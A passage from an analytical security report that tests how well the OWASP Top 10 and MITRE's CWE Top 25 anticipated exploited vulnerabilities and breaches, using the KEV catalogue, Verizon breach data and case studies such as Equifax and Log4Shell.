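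The survey is meant to make up for the lag, but OWASP uses some judgment in applying its results. In 2017, respondents ranked exposure of private information first and cryptographic failures second. OWASP decided that an existing item covered both, and added the risks ranked third and fifth. The team's accounts of the 2025 survey's role differ. OWASP says the survey led it to include two items, supply chain failures and logging. Brian Glas, who handled most of the data, says it also led to the inclusion of "mishandling of exceptional conditions", according to longform.social. Janca recalls that this item almost tied with "lack of application resilience" in the data, and that the team chose it because fixing it would also solve most of the other problem.

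### A comparison with reported vulnerabilities

Sane (2020), in *Is the OWASP Top 10 list comprehensive enough for writing secure code?*, compared the 2017 edition with the vulnerabilities reported to the NVD from 2010 to 2019. The study counted the records for each weakness and checked whether the most common weaknesses were among those that MITRE maps to the OWASP items. The most reported weakness was buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and it isn't on the OWASP list. Sane concluded that the list is not comprehensive enough.

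Cross-site scripting is the only weakness in Sane's top ten that matches the OWASP list by exact CWE number. The study ranks CWE-84, an obscure flaw in handling encoded web addresses, sixth. This is probably an error for CWE-89, SQL injection, which would otherwise be missing despite thousands of reports in that decade. Information exposure, permission errors and cryptographic problems also match OWASP items in substance, so the overlap is five out of ten if the error is corrected. Buffer overflows and out-of-bounds reads mostly affect software written in languages like C, such as browsers and operating systems, which OWASP's list doesn't cover. Sane acknowledges this mismatch. Cross-site request forgery is a fairer example of a gap. It ranked tenth in the reports, but OWASP dropped it in 2017, partly because testers had found it in only 5% of applications.

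The study counts what researchers reported, so it doesn't test whether the list matches exploitation. Cross-site scripting came second in the reports and seventh on the OWASP list, and the study doesn't show which position is closer to its rank among attacks. Most of the reports predate the 2017 edition, so they can't show whether it was a good forecast. Sane's count also leaves out "using components with known vulnerabilities", the item that arguably came closest to predicting a major attack. That item has no weakness number of its own because the component could contain any weakness.

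### The survey's choices compared with the KEV catalogue

The survey's choice of insecure deserialization in 2017 looks good. Programs often store or send the objects they are working with as a string of data, and later rebuild the objects from that string. If an attacker can alter the string, the rebuilt object may run the attacker's commands. OWASP rated insecure deserialization the hardest item on the 2017 list to exploit, and its ranking formula put it eighth.

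Attackers have often exploited deserialization flaws. By the end of 2025, these flaws accounted for 58 of the 1,484 entries in the KEV catalogue, according to *CISA KEV Catalog Expands*, an analysis by Uzbekistan's computer emergency response team (UZCERT). That made deserialization the fifth most common weakness, and two of the four ahead of it were memory errors that rarely occur in web application code. Aviatrix counted 64 cases by June 2026, or 5.2% of the entries it could classify.

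The vote put a known danger on the list before most testing tools could find it, but this was not much of a forecast. Researchers had published working attacks on widely used Java servers in 2015, and two of the researchers behind the discovery, Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence, helped OWASP write the item.

The results for server-side request forgery, which came first in the 2021 survey, are more mixed. In this attack, someone gives a web application an address to fetch, such as the location of a profile picture, but the address points to a machine inside the company's network that the server can reach but the attacker can't. OWASP's introduction to the 2021 edition, *A00:2021*, describes the weakness as fairly rare in the test data, though most contributors tested for it. In an account published by Contrast Security, someone who worked on the edition wrote that the survey "tipped us off"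 to the threat.

SOCRadar's *SSRF vulnerabilities*, a page from a threat intelligence company, lists 22 SSRF flaws in the KEV catalogue by autumn 2026. Eighteen were there by 5 June, when they made up about 1.1% of the catalogue. By number of vulnerabilities, SSRF was a much weaker choice than deserialization. But CISA has linked 10 of the 22 (45%) to ransomware, compared with about 20% of the whole catalogue in Aviatrix's analysis. The sample is small, but it suggests that SSRF flaws do disproportionate damage.

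The timing is less impressive. The practitioners who voted recognized the risk before it was clear in the test data, but attackers were already exploiting it. Twelve of the 22 flaws were public before OWASP released the edition in September 2021, including one in Microsoft Exchange that attackers had used earlier that year to break into tens of thousands of mail servers.

The other item chosen by survey in 2025 was supply chain failures. Half of the respondents ranked it as their top concern, according to Socket, which sells supply chain security tools. Janca says she put the question to the community because she knew that the team did not "have the data to fully support this". The item had the highest average share of affected applications, at 5.19%, but also the fewest occurrences, presumably because few contributors test for it. OWASP notes that it also had the highest average CVSS scores,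 but those averages rest on only 11 CVE records, so they don't mean much.

The KEV catalogue can't yet be used to judge this choice, partly because the choice is recent and partly because the item covers almost none of the catalogue or almost all of it, depending on how it is read. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A03:2025* maps the item to weaknesses such as unmaintained components and obsolete functions, but not to embedded malicious code, which is what an attacker plants when tampering with someone else's software. A count based on that mapping would miss the attacks that people worry about most. But nearly every KEV entry is a known flaw in a product that somebody else made, so for the company using the product, nearly every entry is a supply chain failure.

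### Why nobody can score the logging item

Survey respondents have voted logging failures onto the list three times, but the KEV catalogue can't show whether they were right. Missing logs let intruders stay longer after they get in through some other flaw, and investigators learn less afterwards. The catalogue records only the flaw the intruders used to get in.

For example, intruders at Equifax, the US credit bureau, went unnoticed for about eleven weeks in 2017, partly because an expired certificate had stopped a monitoring device from inspecting encrypted traffic. The KEV catalogue lists the software flaw that let them in but not the expired certificate.

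OWASP supported the logging item with breach studies in which companies typically took over 200 days to detect an intrusion. These studies show that slow detection is a problem, but not how much of the delay better logging would remove, or whether the item deserves its place more than one that OWASP left out. A fair test would compare losses from similar break-ins at companies with good and bad logging, though companies with bad logging would have recorded less of the evidence needed.

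### Six major attacks

The table below gives lead times for six well-known attacks. Each lead time runs from the edition that first named the weakness to the month when attackers first got in or, in the two cases of planted code, first shipped the code.

| Attack | Began | Weakness | First listed | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equifax | May 2017 | Known flaw in a component (Apache Struts) | June 2013 | +47 months |
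| Capital One | March 2019 | Server-side request forgery | September 2021 | −30 months |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | Tampering with a supplier's updates | September 2021 | −18 months |
| Log4Shell | December 2021 | Flaw in a component (Log4j) | June 2013 | +102 months |
| MOVEit | May 2023 | SQL injection | January 2004 or earlier | At least +232 months |
| XZ backdoor | February 2024 | Code planted by a trusted maintainer | September 2021 | +29 months |

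OWASP had named the weakness before the attack in four of the six cases, and the median lead time is 38 months. That is better than the record of the early editions, but it overstates how early the list was. Lead time should run to the first major attack of a given kind, and several of these were not the first. The XZ backdoor came after SolarWinds, which was not the first attack through a supplier's updates. In June 2017, attackers spread the destructive NotPetya malware through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, 51 months before OWASP added software and data integrity failures. Avast's *Here are OWASP's top 10 vulnerabilities in 2021* gives SolarWinds as an example of what that item covers. SQL injection had been on the list for almost two decades before the MOVEit attack, so the long lead time there reflects how long the weakness has lasted more than OWASP's foresight.

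The Equifax breach is the list's clearest predictive success. Attackers stole data on about 147 million people through a flaw in Struts, a framework for building Java websites. The Apache Software Foundation had released a fix two months earlier, so a company that followed the advice in OWASP's 2013 item would have been safe. The attackers got in while OWASP was still taking comments on the disputed 2017 draft.

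OWASP's ranking was much less successful. OWASP published the final 2017 edition about ten weeks after Equifax disclosed the breach in September, and vulnerable components were still in ninth place, as in 2013. The 2017 edition kept the formula from 2010, but with 3 as the worst score for each factor. Vulnerable components scored (2 + 3 + 2)/3 × 2 = 4.7, because OWASP rated their typical impact as moderate (2). A rating of severe (3) would have given 7.0, the same score as the items in second to fourth place. A moderate impact may be right for an average component, but an average rating doesn't reflect the rare flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole server.

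Whether OWASP's list anticipated the Capital One breach depends on how the breach is classified. A former Amazon engineer got the bank's web application firewall to send requests to an internal Amazon address that issues temporary credentials, then used the credentials to copy data on about 106 million people. The technique, server-side request forgery, was not yet on the list. But she could use it because the bank had misconfigured the firewall, and misconfiguration had been listed for years. If the breach is classified as misconfiguration, OWASP had warned of it, but in terms so broad that they would hardly have pointed anyone to this firewall. TechBeacon's report on the 2017 dispute names firewalls of this type among the products that the proposed category "insufficient attack protection" seemed to steer companies towards.

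A warning also helps only those who can act on it. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write logs, and its flaw let attackers run code by getting certain text into a log entry. The first known attacks came before its maintainers had published a fix, so advice about known vulnerabilities could help only against later attacks. In another case, a criminal group used an unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer product, to steal files from more than 2,000 organisations. Only MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, could have used OWASP's advice on injection to prevent the theft.

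In the SolarWinds and XZ attacks, the 2013 advice to keep components up to date could do harm, because the updates contained the malicious code. About 18,000 organisations installed the altered SolarWinds software. Janca used to recommend automatic updates and now says "please don't do auto update". She suggests using only versions that are at least seven days old, since people usually catch malicious packages within a week. That wouldn't have been long enough in these two cases. The SolarWinds code went undetected for about nine months, and an engineer found the XZ backdoor 34 days after its release, when he looked into why his logins had become slow. The 2025 edition puts outdated components and malicious updates in one item, although the defences against them partly conflict.

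### Warnings outside the ten

OWASP also names risks that just miss the list. The 2017 edition ended with eight "additional risks", including server-side request forgery, which was used in the Capital One breach 16 months later. If these count, the lead time for that attack changes from −30 months to +16. But it is easy to list eight more risks, and OWASP didn't rank them. One of the others, clickjacking, in which a page tricks visitors into clicking on something hidden, has caused nothing comparable.

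The 2025 edition has a similar section, with an item called "Inappropriate Trust in AI Generated Code". Janca told longform.social that OWASP "didn't have data" showing that such code causes significantly more risk than code written by people. The team added the item based on community feedback and professional experience. The item advises developers to read and fully understand AI-generated code before they use it. This warning will be hard to check later, because records of exploited flaws don't normally show whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. Janca hopes to get that detail, among others, from post-mortem reports.

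## How much of the breach record a web weakness list could cover

The comparisons so far measured what share of attacks on software flaws the OWASP list covered. But many intruders log in with a stolen password or talk an employee into letting them in, without exploiting a flaw. A list of software weaknesses can't cover those breaches, however well its items are chosen, so it can cover at most the share of breaches that start with an exploited flaw. That share rose from about 5% in 2023 to 31% in 2026.

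### Verizon's breach data

Both figures come from the Data Breach Investigations Report, which the US telecoms company Verizon publishes every year. The 2017 edition used data from 65 organisations and covered 1,935 breaches, according to SecurityWeek (2017). The 2026 edition used data from almost 100 contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers, and covered more than 22,000 breaches. Each edition covers the year to the end of the previous October.

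Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party. This definition excludes most denial-of-service attacks, which were prominent in the Web Hacking Incident Database.

Verizon also sorts breaches into patterns. In 2026, 61% of breaches were "system intrusion", in which attackers combine several techniques, usually to plant ransomware. Social engineering (deceiving people) made up 17%, basic web application attacks 10%, errors such as sending data to the wrong person 8%, and misuse by insiders 3%.

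### How attackers first get in

Verizon excludes errors and insider misuse when it measures how breaches begin. Its 2026 report found that 31% of the remaining breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that began with credential abuse, the use of someone else's password or access key, fell from 22% to 13%.

A change in the categories explains a third of that nine-point fall. Verizon records only one first step for each breach, and in 2026 it added a category for "pretexting", in which the attacker deceives someone in a live conversation. For example, a caller might pose as an employee and ask the help desk for a password reset. Pretexting accounted for 6% of breaches, some of which would previously have counted as credential abuse. Without the new category, credential abuse would have stood at 16%.

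Counting only how intruders first got in also understates the role of passwords, because an intruder who gets in through a flaw may then use stolen passwords to reach other machines. Credential abuse appears at some point in 39% of breaches, compared with about 32% for exploited vulnerabilities.

Verizon's *2017 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2017) found hacking in 62% of breaches and stolen or weak passwords in 81% of those, or half of all breaches. Tenable's *Back to Basics with the 2017 Verizon DBIR* puts exploited vulnerabilities that year in single digits. The 2022 figures are from SecuritySenses' *Why Hackers Love Credentials* (2023), and the 2023 figures are from Verizon (2023).

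| Edition | Exploited vulnerability | Stolen credentials | Phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Under 10% | About 50% | – |
| 2022 | 8% | Nearly 50% | 19% |
| 2023 | 5% | 49% | 12% |
| 2024 | About 15% | 31% | About 15% |
| 2025 | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| 2026 | 31% | 13% | 16% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The 2017 figures count any stage of a breach, while the 2023 figures cover only breaches by outsiders. Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024) reported the 2024 figure for credentials as 38%. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) lowered it to 31%, after Verizon stopped counting some complex breaches under two headings. Still, none of these differences is large enough to explain a sixfold rise in exploited vulnerabilities in three years.

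A few products account for much of the year-to-year change in exploitation. The 2023 edition covers the months after Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j library, yet Verizon's *Results and Analysis* found that exploited vulnerabilities fell from 7% to 5% of all breaches, and partly credited fast patching. A year later, Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) identified 1,567 breach notifications related to the flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer product, and the use of exploits to gain entry almost tripled. During 2024, attackers turned to VPN gateways, the devices that let staff connect to a company's network remotely.

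How Verizon collects its data may also have contributed to the rise from 20% to 31%. For the 2025 edition, Verizon deliberately used only a sample of the available ransomware cases. For 2026, it expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often use one flaw against hundreds of victims, so better records of them could explain some of the rise.

Whatever the cause, the rise makes an unchanged list look better. A list that covers 90% of the flaws attackers exploit would have covered 4.5% of breaches in the 2023 edition and 28% in the 2026 edition. The share of breaches a list could cover also depends on the industry. In 2026, Verizon found that 20% of breaches in healthcare and 38% in manufacturing began with exploited vulnerabilities.

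### Own applications and bought products

The 31% includes flaws in every kind of software, but OWASP mainly addresses people who write web applications, such as the developers of a bank's website. If attackers exploit a VPN gateway, the victim didn't write the faulty code and can only patch the device, restrict access to it or replace it. Flaws in bought products make up much of the KEV catalogue, and privately written code hardly appears there, so the catalogue can't show what share of breaches involved each kind of code.

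The closest thing to a count seems to be Verizon's remark in the 2026 edition that the majority of its "single" exploits, apparently those that needed no other supplier's failure, relied on a flaw in a vendor's product. If this holds for all exploits, and "majority" means anything over half, flaws in software that victims wrote themselves started fewer than 16% of breaches. The true figure is probably much lower. Verizon included exploited vulnerabilities in the measure of third-party involvement it introduced in 2024 because it saw them as failures of quality control by software makers, which suggests that it saw few cases involving software written in-house.

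That measure reached 48% of breaches in 2026, but it also includes breaches at companies that store the victim's data and break-ins through a supplier's connection to the victim, so it doesn't give us the split we need.

Looking at which exploits went through a "web application" doesn't help either. In the 2025 edition, Verizon found that 22% of exploits used as a way in went through VPNs and similar devices at the edge of a network, up from 3% the year before. Web applications still figured prominently, but that category included firewall management consoles, which administrators open in a browser. The flaw in such a console may well be on OWASP's list, as the SQL injection flaw in FortiWeb was. OWASP's advice could have helped Fortinet's developers prevent that flaw, but it couldn't have helped developers at the companies that bought the firewall.

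Many flaws in bought products fall outside OWASP's list, however broadly its categories are read. For the 2026 edition of its report, Verizon looked at which flaws in the KEV catalogue had turned up in scans of about 12,000 organisations. Four of the five most widespread weaknesses were memory errors, each present at more than three quarters of the organisations. These figures show what companies had to patch, not how intruders got in, but they suggest that a company relying on the OWASP list would miss much of its exposure.

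There are two reasons not to count the low share of breaches through companies' own software against OWASP. First, the list may have led companies to fix their applications. Attackers would then have moved on to other targets, making a successful list look irrelevant, and the breach data can't rule this out. Second, investigators can't always tell how a breach began. The four first steps that Verizon tracked in 2026 add up to 66%, so about a third of breaches began in some other way or in a way nobody established. These could easily include quiet thefts through flaws in companies' own websites, which are easier to miss than ransomware attacks because ransomware gangs advertise their victims.

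### Basic web application attacks

One of Verizon's patterns sounds like exactly what OWASP's list is about. Basic web application attacks are simple attacks on a website or online service, with few steps after the attacker gets in. In 2017, web application attacks caused more breaches than any other pattern, according to Miessler, in *Notes and Analysis on the 2017 Verizon DBIR Report*. Verizon's *Basic Web Application Attacks* puts the pattern at a quarter of breaches in the 2023 edition and just over 8% in 2024. Verizon's counts give 11% for 2025 and 10% for 2026. (A chart on the cover of the 2026 edition shows 18% for 2025, perhaps because Verizon has since reclassified some breaches.)

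Most of these attackers logged in with stolen or guessed credentials. In the 2024 edition, Verizon found stolen credentials in 77% of the breaches in this pattern, guessed passwords in 21% and exploited vulnerabilities in 13%. Exploited vulnerabilities were therefore involved in about 115 of these breaches, or 1% of all breaches in that edition. The share with stolen credentials rose to 88% in the 2025 edition. Using stolen credentials was still the most common technique in the 2026 edition, although Verizon also saw more exploitation because of several large cases of unpatched software.

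The 1% figure leaves out some breaches in which attackers exploited web flaws. If attackers go on to plant ransomware, Verizon normally files the breach under system intrusion, which contains about three quarters of the 2026 breaches with an exploited vulnerability. This also makes the pattern's decline difficult to interpret. Verizon suggests that defenders may have made simple attacks harder, or that attackers now do more once they are inside, which could move breaches into system intrusion.

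### Do "authentication failures" cover stolen passwords?

Authentication failures are seventh on the 2025 OWASP list, so the list arguably covers stolen passwords too. Adding credential abuse would raise the 2026 ceiling on the list's coverage from 31% to 44%. Whether credential abuse should count depends on how the attacker got the password and who wrote the login page.

The reply works best for guessed passwords, because developers can limit how often anyone can try to log in and can reject short or default passwords. But Verizon's 2024 edition reported guessing in only 2% of all breaches.

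Credential stuffing is harder to stop. Attackers take usernames and passwords that leaked from one site and try them on others, spreading the attempts across many accounts and internet addresses. Limits on login attempts catch fewer of these attacks, because each password may need only one try. Developers can still require a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, so that the password alone is not enough to log in. A second factor also stops simple phishing, though some attackers relay the code to the real site as the victim enters it.

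Developers can do less about infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and cookies from a person's computer. A login cookie shows a website that the visitor has already signed in, so a thief who has one may not be asked for a second factor. Verizon estimated in 2025 that 46% of infected devices with possible company logins were not managed by a company. Shorter sessions would make stolen cookies expire sooner, but in a two-day sample from one criminal marketplace, Verizon found that 65% of the stolen credentials were on sale within a day of being collected.

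Some leaks are plainly developers' fault but don't involve a login page. For example, programmers sometimes leave access keys in code they publish. Verizon found a median of 94 days between discovery and repair for keys leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In many other cases, the victim's developers had no login page to fix. Verizon says that attackers on the web typically use stolen credentials to get into cloud-based email and collaboration accounts, which victims buy as services. In the 2024 attacks on customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company, intruders mostly used stolen passwords. Snowflake's developers could have required a second login factor, and the customers' administrators could have turned it on, but the customers' own programmers could have done little.

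The customers of Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales platform Salesforce, had even less control. Attackers obtained the access tokens that connected the add-on to Salesforce and used them to take customers' data. Making customers' login pages stricter would not have stopped the attackers, because they never had to log in as a person.

Verizon notes that investigators sometimes can't find out where a stolen credential came from, so there is no exact count of the breaches that better code would have prevented. If OWASP's item covers only guessing, it raises the maximum share of breaches the list could cover by perhaps two percentage points. If it also makes developers responsible for requiring a second factor, it could add more, though attackers have ways around one. In 2025, Verizon found three of these, including relaying the login to the real site, in only 4% of breaches. A fourth,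 bombarding users with login requests in the hope that they approve one, was more common. The 4% may also understate how often attackers could get past a second factor, because they don't need to bypass one that the victim never turned on.

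## The CWE Top 25 compared with the known exploited vulnerabilities

MITRE's CWE Top 25 covers all kinds of software, not just web applications, so the KEV catalogue is a fairer test of it than of the OWASP list. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the Top 25 give the number of exploited vulnerabilities for each weakness on the list.

### From expert consensus to a formula

The first Top 25 came out in 2009. Joe Jarzombek, a CWE board member who posts as Jazz (2025), describes it as a consensus of vulnerability researchers, reached without a scoring system. Experts also chose the 2010 and 2011 lists. MITRE published the next list in 2019, when it began computing the ranks from vulnerability records.

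Jazz names five weaknesses from one category of the 2009 list that are still on the 2025 list. They are cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery, improper input validation (a catch-all for programs that don't check their input) and OS command injection, in which an attacker's input ends up in a command that the operating system runs. All except cross-site request forgery had exploited cases in the year the 2025 list covers, 33 in total. (Jazz gives 36, but the counts he lists add up to 33.) OS command injection had 20 of them, more than any other weakness, so the experts chose well when they listed it, years before anyone kept a catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

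The computed lists multiply how often a weakness appears in CVE records by how severe those vulnerabilities are on average. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula as

score = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count) × (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS) × 100.

Severity hardly affects the ranking in practice, although the formula's frequency and severity fractions both lie between 0 and 1. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to the vulnerabilities of 2019, built top lists of every length from 1 to 124 weaknesses, and compared each with a list based on frequency alone. The two lists never differed by more than three weaknesses. At a length of 20 they had the same members, and only one of the ten most severe weaknesses was on them. VulnCheck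 also found that severity had only a marginal effect on the ranks in the 2024 edition.

Frequency largely determines the order because the score multiplies it by severity, and frequency varies much more. Most weaknesses have few records and a handful have hundreds or more than a thousand, while average severities are fairly close together. In the 2019 data, the highest severity factor was only about three times the lowest, while the highest frequency factor was hundreds of times the lowest.

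Cross-site scripting and insecure deserialization show the effect. In 2019, cross-site scripting was common and mild, with 1,571 records and an average CVSS score of 5.83, while deserialization was rare and severe, with 85 records and an average of 9.01. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that the rarest weakness had one record and that individual vulnerabilities scored from 2 to 10.

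| | Cross-site scripting | Insecure deserialization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency factor | 1,570 / 1,570 = 1 | 84 / 1,570 = 0.054 |
| Severity factor | 3.83 / 8 = 0.479 | 7.01 / 8 = 0.876 |
| Score, MITRE's formula | 47.9 | 4.7 |
| Repaired frequency factor | 1 | 0.747 |
| Repaired severity factor | 0.118 | 0.824 |
| Score, repaired formula | 12 | 62 |

Cross-site scripting scores ten times as high as deserialization, even though the average deserialization flaw is far more dangerous. MITRE's published scores for 2019, which are based on earlier data, were very similar, at 45.69 for cross-site scripting and 4.30 for deserialization.

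The last three rows use the correction that Galhardo and colleagues proposed. It takes the logarithm of the logarithm of each count and divides it by the same quantity for the most common weakness. For deserialization, that is ln(ln 85) / ln(ln 1,571) = 1.49 / 2.00 = 0.747. This compresses the differences between common weaknesses, so the most common weakness has 18 times as many records as deserialization but a frequency factor only a third higher.

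They also corrected a smaller mistake in how MITRE scales average severity. MITRE sets the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest scores of single vulnerabilities, which averages rarely approach, so the severity factor never uses its full range. The corrected formula uses the lowest and highest averages instead (about 5.3 and 9.8, inferred from the published scores). On the resulting list of specific weaknesses, deserialization ranked second and cross-site scripting fell out of the top 20.

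It isn't clear that the repaired list is closer to what attackers do. Attackers exploited 14 deserialization vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022 but only 4 involving cross-site scripting, so the repaired list correctly ranks deserialization above cross-site scripting. But it ranks SQL injection first, although attackers exploited only 6 of those vulnerabilities, and request forgery tenth, although they exploited none. Galhardo and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for how to combine frequency and severity. They wanted a formula that balanced the two, and never tested either version against exploitation.

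MITRE still used the original formula in 2025. It argues that the list should not highlight mistakes developers aren't making. That's a reasonable rule for planning a training course, but it only justifies giving frequency a lot of weight. MITRE also says that low-impact weaknesses should not rank highly however common they are, but the formula doesn't achieve this.

### The 2025 list and the exploited vulnerabilities

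The 2025 edition, the latest, uses 39,080 CVE records from June 2024 to June 2025. By 15 January 2026, 182 of those vulnerabilities were in the KEV catalogue. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks weaknesses by these 182 cases alone.

| Weakness | Rank by exploitation | Exploited vulnerabilities | Rank in Top 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS command injection | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| Use after free (using memory the program has already released) | 2 | 14 | 7 |
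| Out-of-bounds write (writing outside the memory set aside) | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| Missing authentication (a sensitive function that needs no login) | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| Insecure deserialization | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| Path traversal | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Code injection | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Authentication bypass by an alternate path | 8 | 6 | Not listed |
| Heap-based buffer overflow | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Cross-site scripting | 10 | 7 | 1 |

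(Cross-site scripting ranks below two weaknesses with fewer cases because MITRE applied the same formula here, including the severity factor.)

The list has good coverage for 25 entries in a catalogue of more than 900. It includes nine of the ten most exploited weaknesses. The 25 published counts add up to 123, so the list covers 68% of the 182 vulnerabilities, or perhaps slightly less, because a vulnerability with two weakness numbers counts twice.

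A lower figure comes from CISA's vulnerability review of August 2026. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the whole KEV catalogue involves "stubborn" weaknesses, those on the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the same figure for weaknesses that MITRE called "unforgivable" in 2007 because they are well understood and easy to avoid. These are different groups, and Zorz says only three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have met the 2007 standard, so Zorz's description seems more likely to be right. The figure isn't evidence of foresight, because MITRE could call a weakness stubborn only after it had been on the list for years.

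The list's order is much less accurate than its coverage. Cross-site request forgery came third and missing authorization, where software doesn't check whether a user is allowed to do what they ask, came fourth, but neither had any exploited cases. Missing authentication came 21st and had 11 cases, as many as the first four items combined.

MITRE doesn't publish a measure of rank agreement, but its counts are enough to calculate one. Across the 25 weaknesses, with tied items sharing their average position, Spearman's correlation between list rank and exploitation count is 0.33. A random order would produce a correlation at least this high about 5% of the time, so the ranks probably contain a little information about exploitation.

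Most of the disagreement comes from the first four items on the list. The correlation among the other 21 is 0.60, although excluding the four worst-fitting items after seeing the results inflates that figure. The pattern still matters for anyone who works through the list in order, because they would start with those four.

When the 2025 edition came out, Jazz asked MITRE why seven of its 25 weaknesses had no exploited cases. Such weaknesses can make the list because the ranking formula does not include exploitation. The 2024 edition also had seven, although CISA's *2024 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2024) introduced that list as the weaknesses "that adversaries frequently exploit".

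### Do the zeros mean that nobody attacks these weaknesses?

Chance can't explain the absence of request forgery from the exploited vulnerabilities. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports 1,750 records of it, and at the average rate of 182 in 39,080, attackers would have exploited about eight. The two earlier editions, which cover another 433 exploited vulnerabilities, also show no cases.

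Defenders may be missing some attacks. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) points out that a request forgery attack can start with a malicious link sent to the victim outside the affected network. The resulting request is well formed and comes from an authorised user, so traffic monitoring may not detect it. Attacks on authorization can be just as hard to notice, because a firewall would need information about what each user of that particular application is allowed to do.

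But the difficulty of detecting attacks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cross-site scripting also runs in the victim's browser, and CISA still found seven cases of it. MITRE says authentication attacks can be hard to detect too, yet there were 11 cases of missing authentication.

How useful each flaw is to an attacker probably matters more. Missing authentication lets anyone on the internet use a sensitive function without logging in. An attacker often needs an account to exploit missing authorization, and request forgery requires a logged-in victim to follow a link. MITRE also suggests that code-scanning tools find some weaknesses more easily than others, which would raise the number of reports of those weaknesses without making attacks more likely.

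"Classic buffer overflow", in which a program copies data without checking its size, ranked 11th but also had no exploited cases, probably because analysts gave those cases other labels. The closely related stack-based and heap-based buffer overflows had 4 and 6, and out-of-bounds write had 12. Analysts often choose between these labels with little evidence. When MITRE checked 289 exploited vulnerabilities for the 2023 edition, it found that 57 had poor or conflicting information about the underlying weakness and another 25 had too little information to choose a label.

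Labels also affect the list itself. Through 2024, MITRE converted every label to a simplified set of about 130 weaknesses, which moved many specific flaws into broader types. It stopped in 2025. Improper privilege management, which ranked 15th in 2024, had 219 records under its own number and fell off the list. Under the old rules it would have had 633, and MITRE thinks it would probably have stayed.

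The counts are also small, so they can vary widely between editions. OS command injection went from 5 exploited cases in the 2024 edition to 20 in the 2025 edition, and server-side request forgery went from 16 in the 2023 edition to 2 and then 0 in the next two. The counts also leave out older flaws that attackers only recently began exploiting, because MITRE counts only vulnerabilities published in the period each list covers. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that 94 of the vulnerabilities CISA added to the catalogue in 2025 dated from 2024 or earlier, including one from 2007.

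### Did the lists predict the following year?

The 2025 comparison uses reports and attacks that concern the same year's vulnerabilities, so it doesn't test a forecast. The 2023 edition can be tested as a forecast. MITRE based it on vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022, and CISA's *2023 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2023) announced it on 29 June 2023. MITRE's next set of exploited vulnerabilities contains 144 and covers June 2023 to June 2024.

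The 2024 edition is a slightly weaker test. Its data ended in June 2024, but CISA didn't release it until 20 November, nearly halfway through the following year's window. Its ranks can still count as a prediction, but companies could have acted on them for only part of that year.

Coverage was again good. The 2023 Top 25 included nine of the ten weaknesses in MITRE's *2024 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025), and the 2024 Top 25 included eight of the next year's ten. One of the two it missed was heap-based buffer overflow, which the old labelling rules classed as out-of-bounds write, so nine would also be a fair count.

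A 25-item list has plenty of room to include ten weaknesses, though, and a simpler method does better when both lists are limited to ten items. The first ten items of the 2023 and 2024 lists each included only five of the following period's ten most exploited weaknesses. A list of the previous period's ten most exploited weaknesses included seven in both cases.

The table makes the same comparison for the order of the weaknesses, using Spearman correlations calculated from MITRE's published counts. The last column shows how well a weakness's number of exploited vulnerabilities in one period predicts its number in the next.

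| Edition | List rank and exploitation, same period | List rank and exploitation, next period | Exploitation in this period and the next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 2024 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 2025 | 0.33 | – | – |

Past exploitation was a much better guide than the list in both years. The figures for the 2024 edition's next period cover only the 19 weaknesses that stayed on the list in 2025, because MITRE didn't publish counts for most of those that dropped off. The 0.83 may also benefit from hindsight, because MITRE published the counts behind it in November 2024, and they may include vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited after June, during the period being predicted. The 0.62 doesn't have this problem, because MITRE took its data in March 2023, before the next period began.

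MITRE therefore already had better evidence than it used in its ranking. The clearest case is type confusion, in which a program treats data as the wrong kind of object. It had 16 exploited vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022, which put it eighth in MITRE's *2023 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2023), but it ranked 46th on the main list that year, outside the Top 25. In the following period it was the second most exploited weakness under MITRE's scoring, with 6 cases, but ranked 39th on the main list.

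MITRE similarly moved missing authentication down from 20th in 2023 to 25th in 2024, and it then had 11 exploited vulnerabilities, up from 5. MITRE was late to raise code injection. It ranked 23rd in 2023, had the second-highest count of exploited vulnerabilities in the next period, and rose to 11th only in the edition after that.

Updating the list didn't improve its coverage either. Two weaknesses left the Top 25 in 2024. One of them, race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of two operations), had 2 exploited cases in the period the 2024 list covers, while the two new entries had none. So the 2023 list covered slightly more of that period's exploited cases than the 2024 list, which MITRE computed from that period's data.

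### Why another study found a correlation of 0.90

Mell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between a weakness's CVE records and its estimated chance of exploitation, which seems to conflict with the figures of about 0.3 from MITRE's counts.

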